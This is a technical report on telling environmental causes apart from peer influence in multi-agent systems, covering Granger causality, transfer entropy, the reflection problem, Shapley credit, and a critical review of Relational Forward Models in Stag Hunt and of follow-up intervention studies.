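# Explaining agents' behaviour in multi-agent systems: the environment's part and other agents' influence

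## What it means to attribute an agent's behaviour

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment: players in a computer game, cars at a junction, fish in a school, or language models working on a common task. Attributing an agent's behaviour means finding out what caused it. The cause may be the surroundings or what the other agents did, and an observer often cannot easily tell which, because agents that might influence one another also tend to face the same surroundings.

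The simplest setting is a grid world, a board of squares on which software agents move one square at a time. In *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018) trained agents in several such worlds, including one where they collect apples for a reward. In a world like that, agent 1 might turn left, and agent 2 might turn left one step later. Agent 2 may have turned because it saw an apple, because it was following agent 1, or because its *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses what to do in a given situation, sends it left from that square whatever else is going on.

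An observer trying to attribute an agent's behaviour usually has only a *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of states and actions. The observer often also wants to know the *valence* of agent 1's influence on agent 2, which is whether the influence raises or lowers agent 2's *return*. The return is the total reward agent 2 receives from the moment of influence to the end of the episode.

### Three claims behind one word

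"Agent 1 influences agent 2" can mean at least three things, and researchers do not always say which one they have shown.

*Predictive influence* means that knowing agent 1's past improves the forecast of agent 2's behaviour. This is a statistical claim about trajectories, and an observer can check it without intervening on either agent.

*Model reliance* means that a trained model uses information about agent 1 when it forecasts agent 2. The test is to withhold agent 1 from the model's input and see whether the forecast changes. Two models trained on the same trajectories can give different results, so the test describes the model directly and the agents only indirectly.

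*Causal influence* means that agent 2 would have behaved differently had someone made agent 1 act otherwise.

None of these guarantees the others. An overfitted model may rely on agent 1's position even when that position does not help forecast new episodes. A crude model may ignore an agent with a strong causal influence. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) study models that forecast the paths of pedestrians, vehicles and basketball players. They warn that a score near zero for a neighbour does not show that the neighbour has no influence, since the model may never have learned to use information about it.

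The direct test of a causal claim is an *intervention*, which means forcibly setting an agent's action, state or presence and observing what changes. Repeating this over many episodes gives an average effect. A *counterfactual* is narrower. It concerns what would have happened in one particular episode if one thing had been different and all chance events had been the same.

The average effect of an agent's action can be completely different from its counterfactual effect in a particular episode. Suppose agent 2 tosses a coin at every step, copies agent 1 on heads and does the opposite on tails. If we force agent 1 to go left in a thousand episodes and right in another thousand, agent 2 goes left about half the time in both batches, so the intervention has no effect on average. Yet in every episode, with the same coin tosses, a different move by agent 1 would have reversed agent 2's move.

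In ordinary life, nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) explains that a researcher sees at most the outcome under the treatment a person actually received. In a simulator, an experimenter can observe both outcomes by replaying an episode with the same random numbers and one changed move.

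### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Most methods that start from trajectories descend from a definition by the economist Clive Granger. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, wanted a notion of causality that one could test on recorded time series. In the notation of Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, let $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ be the past of all the recorded series and $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}\setminus y_j$ the same record without the past of series $j$. Write $\mathcal{P}(y_{t,i}\mid\cdot)$ for the best possible forecast of series $i$ at time $t$. Then $j$ Granger-causes $i$ if

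$$\operatorname{var}\left[y_{t,i}-\mathcal{P}(y_{t,i}\mid\mathcal{H}_{t-1})\right]<\operatorname{var}\left[y_{t,i}-\mathcal{P}(y_{t,i}\mid\mathcal{H}_{t-1}\setminus y_j)\right].$$

This means that adding the past of $j$ reduces the forecast errors for $i$, even when the forecaster already has everything else on record, including the past of $i$.

Granger causality is only predictive influence, which is why Elvira calls the name misleading. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* warns that even if the money supply Granger-causes national output, it does not follow that the Federal Reserve can use it to steer the economy.

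Makansi and colleagues list three conditions for the causal reading to be sound. Every influence must take time to act. The record must include every common cause of the series it contains. The forecast must also be optimal, meaning that it uses all the statistical information in the past.

Each condition is easy to break. A camera that takes one frame a second will show two quick agents moving together even if one always follows the other, and Granger suspected that apparent instantaneous causality often comes from slow recording or too narrow a choice of variables. Elvira uses a simplified model of the body in which breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure. If the record omits this common cause, a Granger link may appear between heart rate and blood pressure, although changing the heart rate in that model would not change blood pressure. An unrecorded intermediary causes a less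 serious error. If agent 1 scares off a third, unrecorded agent and agent 2 takes the vacated square, agent 1 did influence agent 2, and the observer is wrong only in thinking the effect direct.

The physicist Thomas Schreiber restated the idea in terms of information. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin, and the uncertainty of a variable with probabilities $p(i)$ is its entropy $H=-\sum_i p(i)\log_2 p(i)$. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined the *transfer entropy* from a process $J$ to a process $I$. With one step of memory for each, it is

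$$T_{J\to I}=\sum p(i_{n+1},i_n,j_n)\,\log_2\frac{p(i_{n+1}\mid i_n,j_n)}{p(i_{n+1}\mid i_n)}=H(i_{n+1}\mid i_n)-H(i_{n+1}\mid i_n,j_n).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about $I$'s next state given $I$'s present state, minus the uncertainty that remains once $J$'s present state is also known. Unlike Granger's test in its usual linear form, this measure also detects nonlinear dependence. For jointly Gaussian processes, the two measures agree up to a constant factor.

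Now a new apple appears at every step, on the left or the right of the board with equal chance. Agent 1 reacts at once and agent 2 reacts one step later, so agent 2 always repeats the move agent 1 has just made.

If the record contains only the two agents' moves, agent 2's past doesn't help predict its next move, because each apple falls independently of the last. The uncertainty about that move is 1 bit, and knowing agent 1's latest move removes all of it. The transfer entropy from agent 1 to agent 2 is therefore $1-0=1$ bit, the maximum for a choice between two moves. Schreiber recommends conditioning on a known common driver, which here is the apple's position. That position alone determines agent 2's next move, so agent 1's move adds no information and the transfer entropy falls to $0-0=0$ bits. If we intervene and force agent 1 to go right while the apple lies on the left, agent 2 still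 goes left one step later, so agent 1 had complete predictive influence in the original record but no causal influence.

Recording the apple does not fully solve the problem. A different agent 2, which cannot see apples and only copies agent 1's last move, would produce exactly the same trajectories, apple included. The transfer entropy would therefore again be 1 bit without the apple and 0 bits with it, but forcing agent 1's move would now change agent 2's move every time. The zero is misleading because agent 1 tracks the apple perfectly, which makes its move and the apple's position interchangeable as data. The theorem behind the three conditions excludes such cases by also assuming *faithfulness*, which means roughly that no real causal link is hidden by an exact coincidence in the statistics.

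If agent 1 sometimes makes mistakes, an observer can more easily tell whether agent 2 is following the apple or copying agent 1. Suppose agent 1 misses the apple one time in ten. If agent 2 follows the apple, agent 1's move still carries 0 bits about agent 2's move beyond what the apple gives. If agent 2 copies agent 1, including its mistakes, agent 1's move carries about 0.47 bits more than the apple gives. The mistakes therefore provide some of the evidence the observer would get by forcing agent 1's move.

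Real data seldom identify a common cause. Schreiber applied transfer entropy to the heart and breath rates of a sleeping patient and found more transfer from heart to breath than from breath to heart, but noted that both signals could be responding to some external trigger, which no formula applied to those two signals alone could rule out.

### Surroundings or peers?

Social scientists faced this difficulty long before anyone trained software agents. Two of their results deserve a detailed account, one about groups and the other about pairs of linked individuals.

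Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked when an observer can infer that the average behaviour of a group influences its members. There are three standard explanations for why members of a group tend to behave alike. An *endogenous* effect exists if an individual's behaviour varies with the behaviour of the group, as when a pupil is more likely to drop out of school because many classmates do. A *contextual* effect exists if it varies with the group's fixed characteristics, such as the classmates' family backgrounds. *Correlated* effects involve no social influence. The pupils behave alike because they have similar characteristics or face the same conditions. Manski named the task of separating these explanations the *reflection problem*. His later lecture compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move almost simultaneously. Without some knowledge of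 optics, an observer cannot tell from the movements, however long they watch, whether the image causes the person's movements, the person causes the image's, or something else causes both.

A little algebra shows how bad it gets. The linear model in the 1991 working paper of the same title, Manski (1991), is

$$y=\beta\,E(y\mid x)+z'\gamma+u,$$

where $y$ is an individual's behaviour, $x$ defines the group, $E(y\mid x)$ is the group's mean behaviour, $z$ stands for whatever acts on the individual directly, and $u$ is noise that averages to zero. The peer effect is $\beta$. Suppose many groups of agents play in separate arenas, $y$ is how often an agent goes left, and $z$ is the number of apples on the left, the same for everyone in an arena. Taking averages within an arena gives $E(y\mid x)=\beta E(y\mid x)+\gamma z$, and so $E(y\mid x)=\gamma z/(1-\beta)$. Say the observer finds two more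 left moves for each additional apple. Then $\beta=0$ with $\gamma=2$ fits: the agents ignore each other and respond strongly to apples. But $\beta=0.5$ with $\gamma=1$ fits just as well: they respond weakly to apples and follow the crowd. More data of the same sort will only confirm the ratio.

Manski found that the data cannot identify $\beta$ in this model when group membership determines $z$, as here, or when $z$ is statistically independent of membership. The data can identify it only when the two are "moderately" related. These results assume that the observer knows who belongs to whose group, because without that knowledge the observer cannot infer the group's influence.

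*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that knowing exactly who is linked to whom, and who acted first, is not enough in general to tell whether one person influenced another. In its example, a parent asks whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him, which is *contagion*. He might jump because the two became friends through a shared taste for thrills, which is *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or both might jump because the bridge they are standing on is falling down.

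Contagion between friends can be confused with hidden similarity. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's past behaviour is evidence about Joey's hidden traits, and these are evidence about Ian's traits because friends tend to be alike. Ian's traits in turn affect what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no effect on Ian, and this remains true after controlling for Ian's own past behaviour.

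Shalizi and Thomas also tested a method that Christakis and Fowler proposed for telling influence apart from similarity. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. An asymmetry in the estimates would then be a sign of influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody, each person's outcome depended on a hidden trait, and similar people tended to become friends. The estimated effect of the named friend was negative in 4,010 of 5,000 runs, whereas an unbiased estimate would be negative in about half. The difference between the two directions was positive in roughly 77% of runs, so the asymmetry can appear without any influence.

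Observers can also make the opposite mistake. In another of their simulations, people copied randomly chosen neighbours, and their fixed traits had no effect on their choices. Traits and choices still became statistically associated because similar people were neighbours, and the direction of the association even flipped during a run. An observer could easily have attributed the choices to people's traits, although they had spread by imitation.

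Telling these explanations apart requires information from outside the trajectories, or an intervention on the system. One option is to measure the hidden traits, or at least enough of them to account for either the behaviour or the ties. This is hard with people. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), it generally takes a high degree of control over data collection, and the available network data are highly unlikely to suffice. Another option is to compare Joey with someone who resembles Ian just as much but who, for independent reasons, cannot influence Ian. Any excess in Joey's apparent effect is then presumably real. Shalizi and Thomas sketch a third approach, which ignores the ties. It splits everyone at random into two halves, predicts one half's behaviour from the other half's past while controlling for the first half's own past, and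 averages over many splits. Under their assumptions, some predictive power remains only if there is contagion, though they concede that the test may be very weak. The test would not help with the apple, which any agent can see whether or not it has ties.

Intervention separates contagion from similarity more clearly than observation does. Restraining Joey makes Ian less likely to jump only if there was contagion. Randomly assigning individuals to groups also helps, because it stops similarity from determining who is grouped with whom. Neither method is usually feasible with human friendships, but both often are with software agents, so a study of such agents that relies on observation alone should have a reason for doing so.

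### Dividing credit among several agents

Even if an observer can test what happens without a given agent, they must still decide how to divide the credit when there are three or more agents. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ candidate agents and let $\nu(S)$ be the worth of a subset $S$. If the worth is the accuracy of a forecasting model that receives only the agents in $S$, each agent's share of the credit measures how much the model relies on that agent. The worth might instead be the reward a team earns when only the agents in $S$ take part, and the shares then measure causal effects. People confuse the two measures partly because the arithmetic is the same.

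*Leave-one-out* scores agent $i$ by the change in worth when $i$ alone is removed, $\nu(N)-\nu(N\setminus\{i\})$. It is intuitive and takes little computation, but it fails badly when agents duplicate each other. If two neighbours carry the same information, and that information is worth 6 whether one or both are present, each scores 0 because removing it alone leaves the worth at 6. Yet removing both reduces the worth to 0.

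The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages the contribution of $i$ over all the orders in which the members of the group could join:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\bigl(\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the example, each neighbour joins first in one of the two orders, adding 6, and second in the other, adding 0. Each therefore gets a score of $(6+0)/2=3$, and the two scores add up to the total of 6.

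Shapley seems to handle that example better, but leave-one-out distinguishes a spare neighbour from an indispensable one, and Shapley does not. If each neighbour is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 6, both neighbours are indispensable. Leave-one-out then gives each of them 6, which adds up to twice the pair's worth, whereas it gives a spare neighbour 0. Shapley gives each of them 3, the same score it gave when either neighbour was a spare.

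*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015), a critique of transfer entropy, explains the source of the problem. The information that two inputs give about an output splits into a part unique to each input, a redundant part that either input supplies, and a synergistic part that only both together supply. An input provides its unique part plus the redundant part when considered alone, and its unique part plus the synergistic part when added to the other input. Leave-one-out measures the second quantity, so it gives an input no credit for information that the other also supplies. For two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the two quantities. Transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past, so it also discards the information that the source's and target's pasts share and includes what only both together reveal.

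Calculating Shapley scores exactly soon becomes impractical as agents are added, because the number of subsets doubles with each one, and twenty agents already make over a million. Researchers must also decide what to put in place of a missing agent, because a model usually needs some input there. Setting part of an image to zero, for instance, makes it black, and black pixels are themselves a signal, as Makansi and colleagues point out. Different replacements can give different scores, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used.

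### Graphs of entities and links

Researchers often represent a scene with several agents as a *graph*. Each agent or object is a node, and a directed link runs from a *sender* to a *receiver*, such as from an apple to agent 2 or from agent 1 to agent 2. A graph-based model computes a vector for every link, called the *message*, and combines the messages arriving at an agent to predict what that agent will do. Tacchetti and colleagues used such messages to study what drives agents' behaviour, with only behavioural trajectories as data. The format is attractive because researchers can examine a single link and ask how much it matters.

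But the links in such a graph are part of a model, and a strong link is first evidence of model reliance. Pairwise scores can also miss joint influence. In one example from James and colleagues, two random series jointly determine a third, which is 1 when their previous values differ and 0 when they agree. The transfer entropy from either series to the third is 0 bits, but it is 1 bit when the other series is known. (The coin-tossing agent works the same way, with the coin as one of the two series.) A graph drawn from the pairwise scores would show three nodes and no links, even though two of the series completely determine the third.

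## Relational Forward Models in the Stag Hunt game

At the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations, Tacchetti and colleagues at DeepMind presented a graph-based model for the "social analysis" of multi-agent systems. They argued that existing tools analysed one agent at a time. They wanted to find out what drives each agent's behaviour, how agents influence one another, and what in the environment makes that influence stronger or weaker, helpful or harmful. Their *Relational Forward Model* takes a description of the board and forecasts either every agent's next action or every agent's return. After training it, they measured the messages inside it and cut links to see how the forecasts changed.

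### The game and its players

The researchers trained the model on three small games and did the social analysis on one of them, Stag Hunt. Two agents move for 32 steps around an arena with twelve apples and three stags. The stags don't move, and each covers a square of four tiles. An agent collects an apple by stepping on it, for a reward of 5. A stag brings a reward of 10, but only if both agents step on the same one. Collected apples and captured stags become unavailable, and each has a small chance of returning at every later step. All positions are random at the start of an episode.

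The agents therefore have reason to coordinate over stags and compete over apples. At each step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. The researchers trained a population of four agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward by trial and error, and drew the players for each episode at random from the four. The agents shared no network weights and had no communication channel, so they could influence each other only through what happened on the board.

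This setting is close to ideal for an observer. Every agent sees the whole arena, and the record contains the whole arena too, so any apple or stag that influences both agents' behaviour at once is in the data. However, each agent's policy includes a memory, and the record omits its contents. The record also doesn't identify which of the four learners is playing.

### From the board to a forecast

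Tacchetti and colleagues represented each moment of the game as a graph. Every agent, apple and stag is a node, described by its position, type, availability and last action. Entries that don't apply, such as an apple's last action, are zero. A link runs from every apple and stag to every agent, and from each agent to the other. With two agents and a total of 15 apples and stags, that makes $15\times 2+2=32$ links, of which 16 arrive at each agent.

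The researchers gave the links no features in the input, only a sender and a receiver. The network computes any information a link carries later. The researchers describe this information as a representation of the sender's effect on the receiver.

The computation uses a standard building block, the graph network. Let $v_i$ be the vector for node $i$, $e_k$ the vector for link $k$, $s_k$ and $r_k$ the sender and receiver of that link, and $u$ a vector for the graph as a whole. One block updates them in this order:

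$$e'_k=\phi^e\left(e_k,\,v_{r_k},\,v_{s_k},\,u\right)$$

$$v'_i=\phi^v\Big(\sum_{k:\,r_k=i}e'_k,\;v_i,\;u\Big)$$

$$u'=\phi^u\Big(\sum_k e'_k,\;\sum_i v'_i,\;u\Big)$$

Each $\phi$ is a small neural network. The link network $\phi^e$ takes the sender and the receiver, such as an apple and agent 1, and produces the message $e'_k$. The node network $\phi^v$ adds up the messages arriving at agent 1 and combines the total with the information already in agent 1's node. The graph-level network $\phi^u$ then does the same for the whole board. All links share one $\phi^e$, so the network has to learn how apples matter to agents in general rather than a separate rule for each apple.

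A Relational Forward Model stacks three of these blocks. The *encoder* processes the raw board. Its networks have one hidden layer, 64 units and the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The middle block has the same form, but its three networks are gated recurrent units, which carry forward from each step to the next a memory of 32 numbers for each node, each link and the whole graph. The *decoder* is built like the encoder and outputs the forecasts. Because a graph block comes before the memory, the memory can store relations between entities as well as their current states. For example, it can store that agent 2 has closed in on a particular stag for several steps.

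To train the model, the researchers recorded 500,000 episodes played by agents that had finished learning, and they kept another 2,500 for testing and analysis. They trained it for a million steps on batches of 128 episodes, using a loss that was higher when the model gave less probability to the action an agent took.

### How well the model forecasts

The score was the mean length of a perfect roll-out, meaning the number of steps from the start of an episode before the forecast was wrong for any agent. This is a severe measure. Höpner (2020) noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models* that a model that errs only at the first step scores zero.

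The baselines included two existing graph-based models. Neural Relational Inference infers the links from the trajectories instead of taking them as input, and the Vertex Attention Interaction Network reduces each link to a single attention weight. The researchers also tested two weakened versions of their own model, one without memory and one with each node linked only to itself. They also trained an ordinary recurrent network that received all the node features as a single list.

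In Cooperative Navigation, where two agents must each cover one of two tiles, every model scored about the same. In the Coin Game, agents have to work out from a teammate's moves which colour of coin is good. The full model beat Neural Relational Inference in both the Coin Game and Stag Hunt, by a margin the paper calls substantial. Vitaly Kurin, in his notes on Tacchetti and colleagues, puts the gap at about one more correct step. The full model also beat the attention network throughout, and the version without memory beat it in Stag Hunt. The ordinary recurrent network and the version without links between entities did worst.

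Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that most of the predictive power comes from relations between entities rather than from the entities' states. That may be right, but it is little evidence of social influence, because the version without relations lost its links from apples and stags as well as its links from teammates. Information about an apple could reach an agent's forecast only through the graph-level vector, which adds together everything on the board, so this version will forecast badly whether or not teammates matter. To show that one agent has predictive influence on another, the researchers would have had to remove only the links between agents. None of their action-forecasting comparisons does this.

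### Message length as a measure of influence

The paper's main tool for social analysis is the Euclidean norm, or length, of a message, which is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ for a message $(a,b)$. Tacchetti and colleagues propose that the longer the message on a link, the more the sender influences the receiver.

They first ranked the apples and stags around an agent by message length and measured how the agent's distance to each one changed at the next step. The agent was about to approach or move away from the entity with the longest message, and predictive power fell sharply further down the ranking. So message length helps predict behaviour. But agents in this game tend to go for what is close, and the paper does not compare message length with distance, which might have predicted behaviour nearly as well.

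Message length also changed over time as hoped. The message from a stag to an agent grew substantially when the stag became available and shrank when the agents captured it. An agent has no reason to head for a stag it cannot capture, so the right answer is known here, which makes this a fair check.

The results for the link between the two agents matter most for influence between agents, but nobody knows the right answer to compare them with. The paper describes one of these results in two different ways. According to the main text, the message between teammates was longer just before they captured a stag than just after. According to the caption of the accompanying chart, it was longer once a stag had become available than just before ($p<0.05$). These are different events, but both descriptions fit the idea that teammates matter more to each other while there is a stag to hunt. Apples,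 which an agent can collect alone, had no such effect when they became available ($p=0.27$).

The message between teammates was also longer when fewer apples were left (correlation $r=-0.39$), which the researchers attributed to competition for a scarce resource. The number of apples accounts for roughly 15% of the variation in message length ($r^2 \approx 0.15$), and the correlation could have another cause. An episode starts with all twelve apples and they come back slowly, so apples are probably scarcer late in an episode. Anything else that changes over the 32 steps, including the contents of the model's memory, could therefore produce a similar correlation.

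### Why the length of a message can mislead

A more basic objection, which is this report's own, is that two networks can make identical forecasts on every possible board and still differ in which message is longer.

Suppose each message consists of two numbers, and agent 1 receives $(3,1)$ from an apple and $(1,2)$ from its teammate. We triple the weights and the bias that produce the second number, which triples that number in every message. In the networks that receive the messages, we then divide by three every weight that multiplies the second number.

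| | Message from the apple | Message from the teammate | Longer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (3, 1), length 3.16 | (1, 2), length 2.24 | apple |
| Edited network | (3, 3), length 4.24 | (1, 6), length 6.08 | teammate |

In the original network, the two messages add up to $(4,3)$, so a unit in the next layer with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ receives $4w_1+3w_2$. In the edited network, the total is $(4,9)$ and the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2/3$, so the unit receives the same amount, $4w_1+9w_2/3$. Every later number in the network, including the forecasts, is therefore unchanged. The ReLU function doesn't affect this, because tripling a positive number before or after it gives the same result and a negative number becomes zero either way.

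Both networks fit the training data equally well, so no number of trajectories would give a reason to prefer one. But a researcher who measured message lengths would conclude from one network that agent 1 was mainly responding to the apple, and from the other that it was mainly responding to its teammate. Comparisons over time have the same problem. If $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$ are messages on a single link at two moments, the measured influence falls in the original network and rises in the edited one.

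*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a closely related result for pruning neural networks, where the aim is to remove the least important units. Ranking units by the variance of their activity has the same problem, because rescaling units and compensating in the next layer can put them in any order. The remedy is to weight each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights. A similar correction would work for messages. If the outgoing weights in the example both have size 1 in the original network, they have sizes 1 and 1/3 in the edited one, and multiplying each number in a message by the corresponding size gives $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$ in both networks.

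*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) studied graph networks that learn to predict the motion of particles, a case where researchers know what the messages should be. The forces on a particle add up, and so do the messages arriving at its node. If the node network turns each message into the right force, and the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces, it must be a linear function of the messages. When a message has as many numbers as a force has components, that function is generally invertible, so each message is a linear transformation of the true force. Such a transformation could triple the second component and leave the others unchanged, so ranking the forces by message length can give the wrong order even when the network computes every force correctly.

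*SymTorch* (2026) repeats this derivation and recommends checking the learned messages by fitting them to the true forces with a linear regression. This check requires knowing the true forces. Stag Hunt has no list of true influences to fit the messages to, and the 64-unit networks don't limit a message to the size of some underlying quantity.

Another weakness of length, unrelated to scale, is that a message can be very long even if it is the same on every board. Such a message carries no information, and the next layer can absorb it as a constant. A message's importance depends on how it varies and how the rest of the network responds to that variation.

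The measured correlations still hold despite this argument. Training does not favour misleading scales, and in the network that Tacchetti and colleagues trained, long messages did tend to come from entities that mattered to the forecast. But the argument does mean that researchers can't assume message length shows influence in a new case, where there is no independent check. They could at least train several networks from different random starting weights and see whether the rankings agree. It would be better to measure how the forecast changes when a link is removed.

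### Cutting a link to measure valence

The researchers did cut links when they turned to valence. They trained a second Relational Forward Model to forecast each agent's return instead of its next action, using the squared error as the penalty. For agent 1 they then compared two forecasts, one from the full graph and one from a graph without the link from agent 2. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the states of the two agents, $z$ for everything else on the board, and $M$ for the model:

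$$\hat R_{\text{full}}=M(s_1,s_2,z),\qquad \hat R_{\text{pruned}}=M(s_1,z)\approx\int M(s_1,s_2,z)\,p(s_2\mid s_1,z)\,ds_2 .$$

They conclude that agent 2 is helping agent 1 if $\hat R_{\text{full}}$ is larger, and hindering it if $\hat R_{\text{full}}$ is smaller. This avoids the rescaling problem, because forecasts of return are in units of reward and editing the network as in the example would not change them.

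Tacchetti and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of graphs with and without links between teammates. A network trained only on complete graphs would always have added up 16 messages for each agent, so adding up only 15 after a link is removed might distort its forecast simply because this never happened in training. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting the average return over all the cases it cannot tell apart. With the link gone, those cases include many different states of agent 2, so the pruned forecast approximates an average over what agent 2 might be doing, which is a principled way to stand in for a missing agent.

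The pruned forecast describes a game in which agent 2 is present and doing what it usually does in such a situation, not a game without agent 2. This is easy to forget when the comparison is described in terms of "helping" and "hindering".

In an invented example, agent 1 is waiting on a stag. In 20% of the recorded situations of this kind, agent 2 is close by, and agent 1 goes on to earn 30 on average. In the other 80%, agent 2 is on the far side of the board, and agent 1 earns 20. The pruned forecast is $0.2\times 30+0.8\times 20=22$. When agent 2 is close by, the score is $30-22=8$, which counts as helping. When agent 2 is far away, the score is $20-22=-2$, which counts as hindering.

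Suppose the researchers also ran the game without agent 2, and agent 1 earned only 15 because it could never capture a stag. Agent 1 would then earn 5 more with the distant teammate than with no teammate, since the teammate may still come over later, but the teammate's score is still negative.

The scores in the example average out to zero: $0.2\times 8-0.8\times 2=0$. This must happen if the pruned forecast is the average of the full forecasts, because the differences between them then cancel. If agent 2 always came when agent 1 waited on a stag, the pruned forecast would already be 30 and agent 2 would score zero. According to the paper, the pruned model can use agent 1's state and the rest of the board to infer where agent 2 probably is, so the more predictable a teammate is, the less credit or blame it receives.

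Under the update equations, cutting the link may not remove all information about agent 2. Agent 2's node still contributes to the graph-level vector, which the next block feeds into agent 1's node. The pruned forecast could therefore still depend on agent 2, which would make the score too close to zero.

The researchers reported that the score was positive around the time of a stag capture, and higher just before it than just after. Kurin doubted that this was surprising. An agent has less return left to earn after a capture than before it, so any difference between two forecasts of that return will tend to shrink too, and he wondered whether a percentage would be a better measure. The rules give another reason to expect the result, because no agent can capture a stag alone, so a teammate standing on the right tiles raises agent 1's return. The model therefore recovered a dependence that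 the researchers already knew about, which is a useful check, but the paper has no comparable check for a case where the answer was not obvious.

### Höpner's replication

In the last part of the original paper, the researchers built a Relational Forward Model into a learning agent. They gave the agent's policy the model's forecasts of teammates' next moves as an extra layer of its input image. In Stag Hunt, the agent with the forecasts scored above 25 after around 600,000 steps, while an agent without them took around a million. If forecasts of a teammate's moves help an agent learn, those moves presumably matter to how the agent should play.

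In a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Höpner asked whether simpler methods could do as well. He rebuilt the model and compared it with conditional action frequency models, which simply count how often an agent took each action under given conditions. The basic version uses the agent's last action and its distance from the nearest apple, or from the nearest tile in Cooperative Navigation. A second version adds the other agent's position, and a third adds a longer history of the agent's own actions.

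The Relational Forward Model achieved longer perfect roll-outs than all three tables in both games. But Höpner's version was much less accurate than the original, and he could not establish why. When he rebuilt the ordinary recurrent network from the original comparison, it also did worse than the published results in Cooperative Navigation. He took this as a sign that the difference came from the episodes, perhaps because his agents were less predictable. He also acknowledged that he might have misunderstood part of the method, which had no public code.

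His tables include a comparison that the original paper lacks. Adding the other agent's position made the perfect roll-outs longer in both games but did not improve overall accuracy. This is some evidence of predictive influence between agents, mostly early in an episode, when an agent is choosing which apple or tile to go for. The evidence is weak in Stag Hunt because the basic table includes only the nearest apple, so the other agent's position may have partly served as a proxy for the rest of the board.

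Höpner's agents reached rewards similar to those in the original paper's learning curves, but they did not cooperate. In Stag Hunt they raced each other to the nearest apple and did not try to meet on a stag. This may be because he trained each agent against the same partner throughout instead of drawing partners from a population. The same rules can therefore produce agents that hunt together or agents that only compete, so an analysis of one population does not describe influence in Stag Hunt in general.

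The learning results replicated in part. In Stag Hunt, an agent with the model needed about three million fewer steps to reach a reward of 20 than an agent without any model. However, it needed far more computation per step, and the agent without a model reached that reward up to ten hours sooner. The Stag Hunt results with the simple tables varied too much between runs to interpret, so it remained unclear whether the tables would have offered a better trade-off between steps and computation.

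In Cooperative Navigation, the forecasts made no noticeable difference. Höpner also gave the learning agent the true action probabilities from its teammate's policy, but these did not help either. One explanation is that the agent could not use information in that form. Höpner thought it more likely that an agent can play this game well without taking its teammate into account, because it can go to the nearest tile and move on to the other if the first is occupied. An accurate forecast of another agent's behaviour can therefore fail to help the agent that receives it.

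Höpner did not test message length or the valence score.

### Forecasts tested against real interventions

Two years after the original paper first appeared, Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues, including Tacchetti, carried out a series of interventions in *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020). They trained three models on ordinary episodes to forecast returns, used them to choose changes to the game, and then made those changes in the simulator to see what happened. The models were a Relational Forward Model without the recurrent memory, a convolutional network (a type designed for images), and a plain feedforward network.

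The experiments used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, with five players each. In Cleanup, apples grow only while the players keep the waste in an aquifer low, and a player cannot collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy players can permanently strip a field. The aim was to change each game to raise or lower either the group's total return or its inequality, measured by the Gini index. In Cleanup, the possible changes came about a third of the way through the episode and included moving one player to one of seven places or shifting the waste. In Harvest, they were adding or removing a section of wall near the start of the episode.

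The method chooses an intervention by trying different edits to a snapshot of the game, forecasting every player's return from each edited snapshot, and picking the edit with the best forecast for the group. The training data, about 200,000 episodes per game, contained no interventions.

The researchers compared the results with choosing at random and with a strong rival that had access to the real simulator. The rival tried every possible change four times and picked the one with the best average. On 11 of the 20 combinations of game, type of change and goal, the rival clearly beat both random choice and any fixed rule, and the researchers kept those 11 for the test. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and the rival 100%, the three learned models averaged 56%. The Relational Forward Model beat random choice on all 11 tasks, while each of the others did worse than random on two. Working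 from the published mean effects, its own average comes to about 67%, and it varies a great deal with the kind of change:

| Change to the game | Tasks | Relational Forward Model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a player (Cleanup) | 3 | 109% |
| Moving waste (Cleanup) | 1 | 70% |
| Removing a wall (Harvest) | 3 | 77% |
| Adding a wall (Harvest) | 4 | 28% |

A score above 100% is possible because the rival method was based on only four noisy runs of each change, whereas the model was trained on a very large number of episodes. When the aim was to lower the group's total return by moving a player, the model's choices reduced it by an average of 96.7, from a normal total of about 1,570. The rival's choices reduced it by 71.8, and random moves by 4.5.

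Kramár and colleagues explain why a model trained on correlations can get causal effects right. If the present state contains everything that bears on the future (the *Markov* property), no hidden factor can link the state to later returns. The average return after a state is then the same whether the game reached that state on its own or someone put it there. Their games came close to having this property, with the players' memories as the exception. The forecasts must also be accurate for the edited state, which requires similar states in the training data. Players move all over the map in ordinary episodes, so the training data include states similar to those created by moving a player. Free-floating walls never occur in these episodes, so the scores for added walls are poor.

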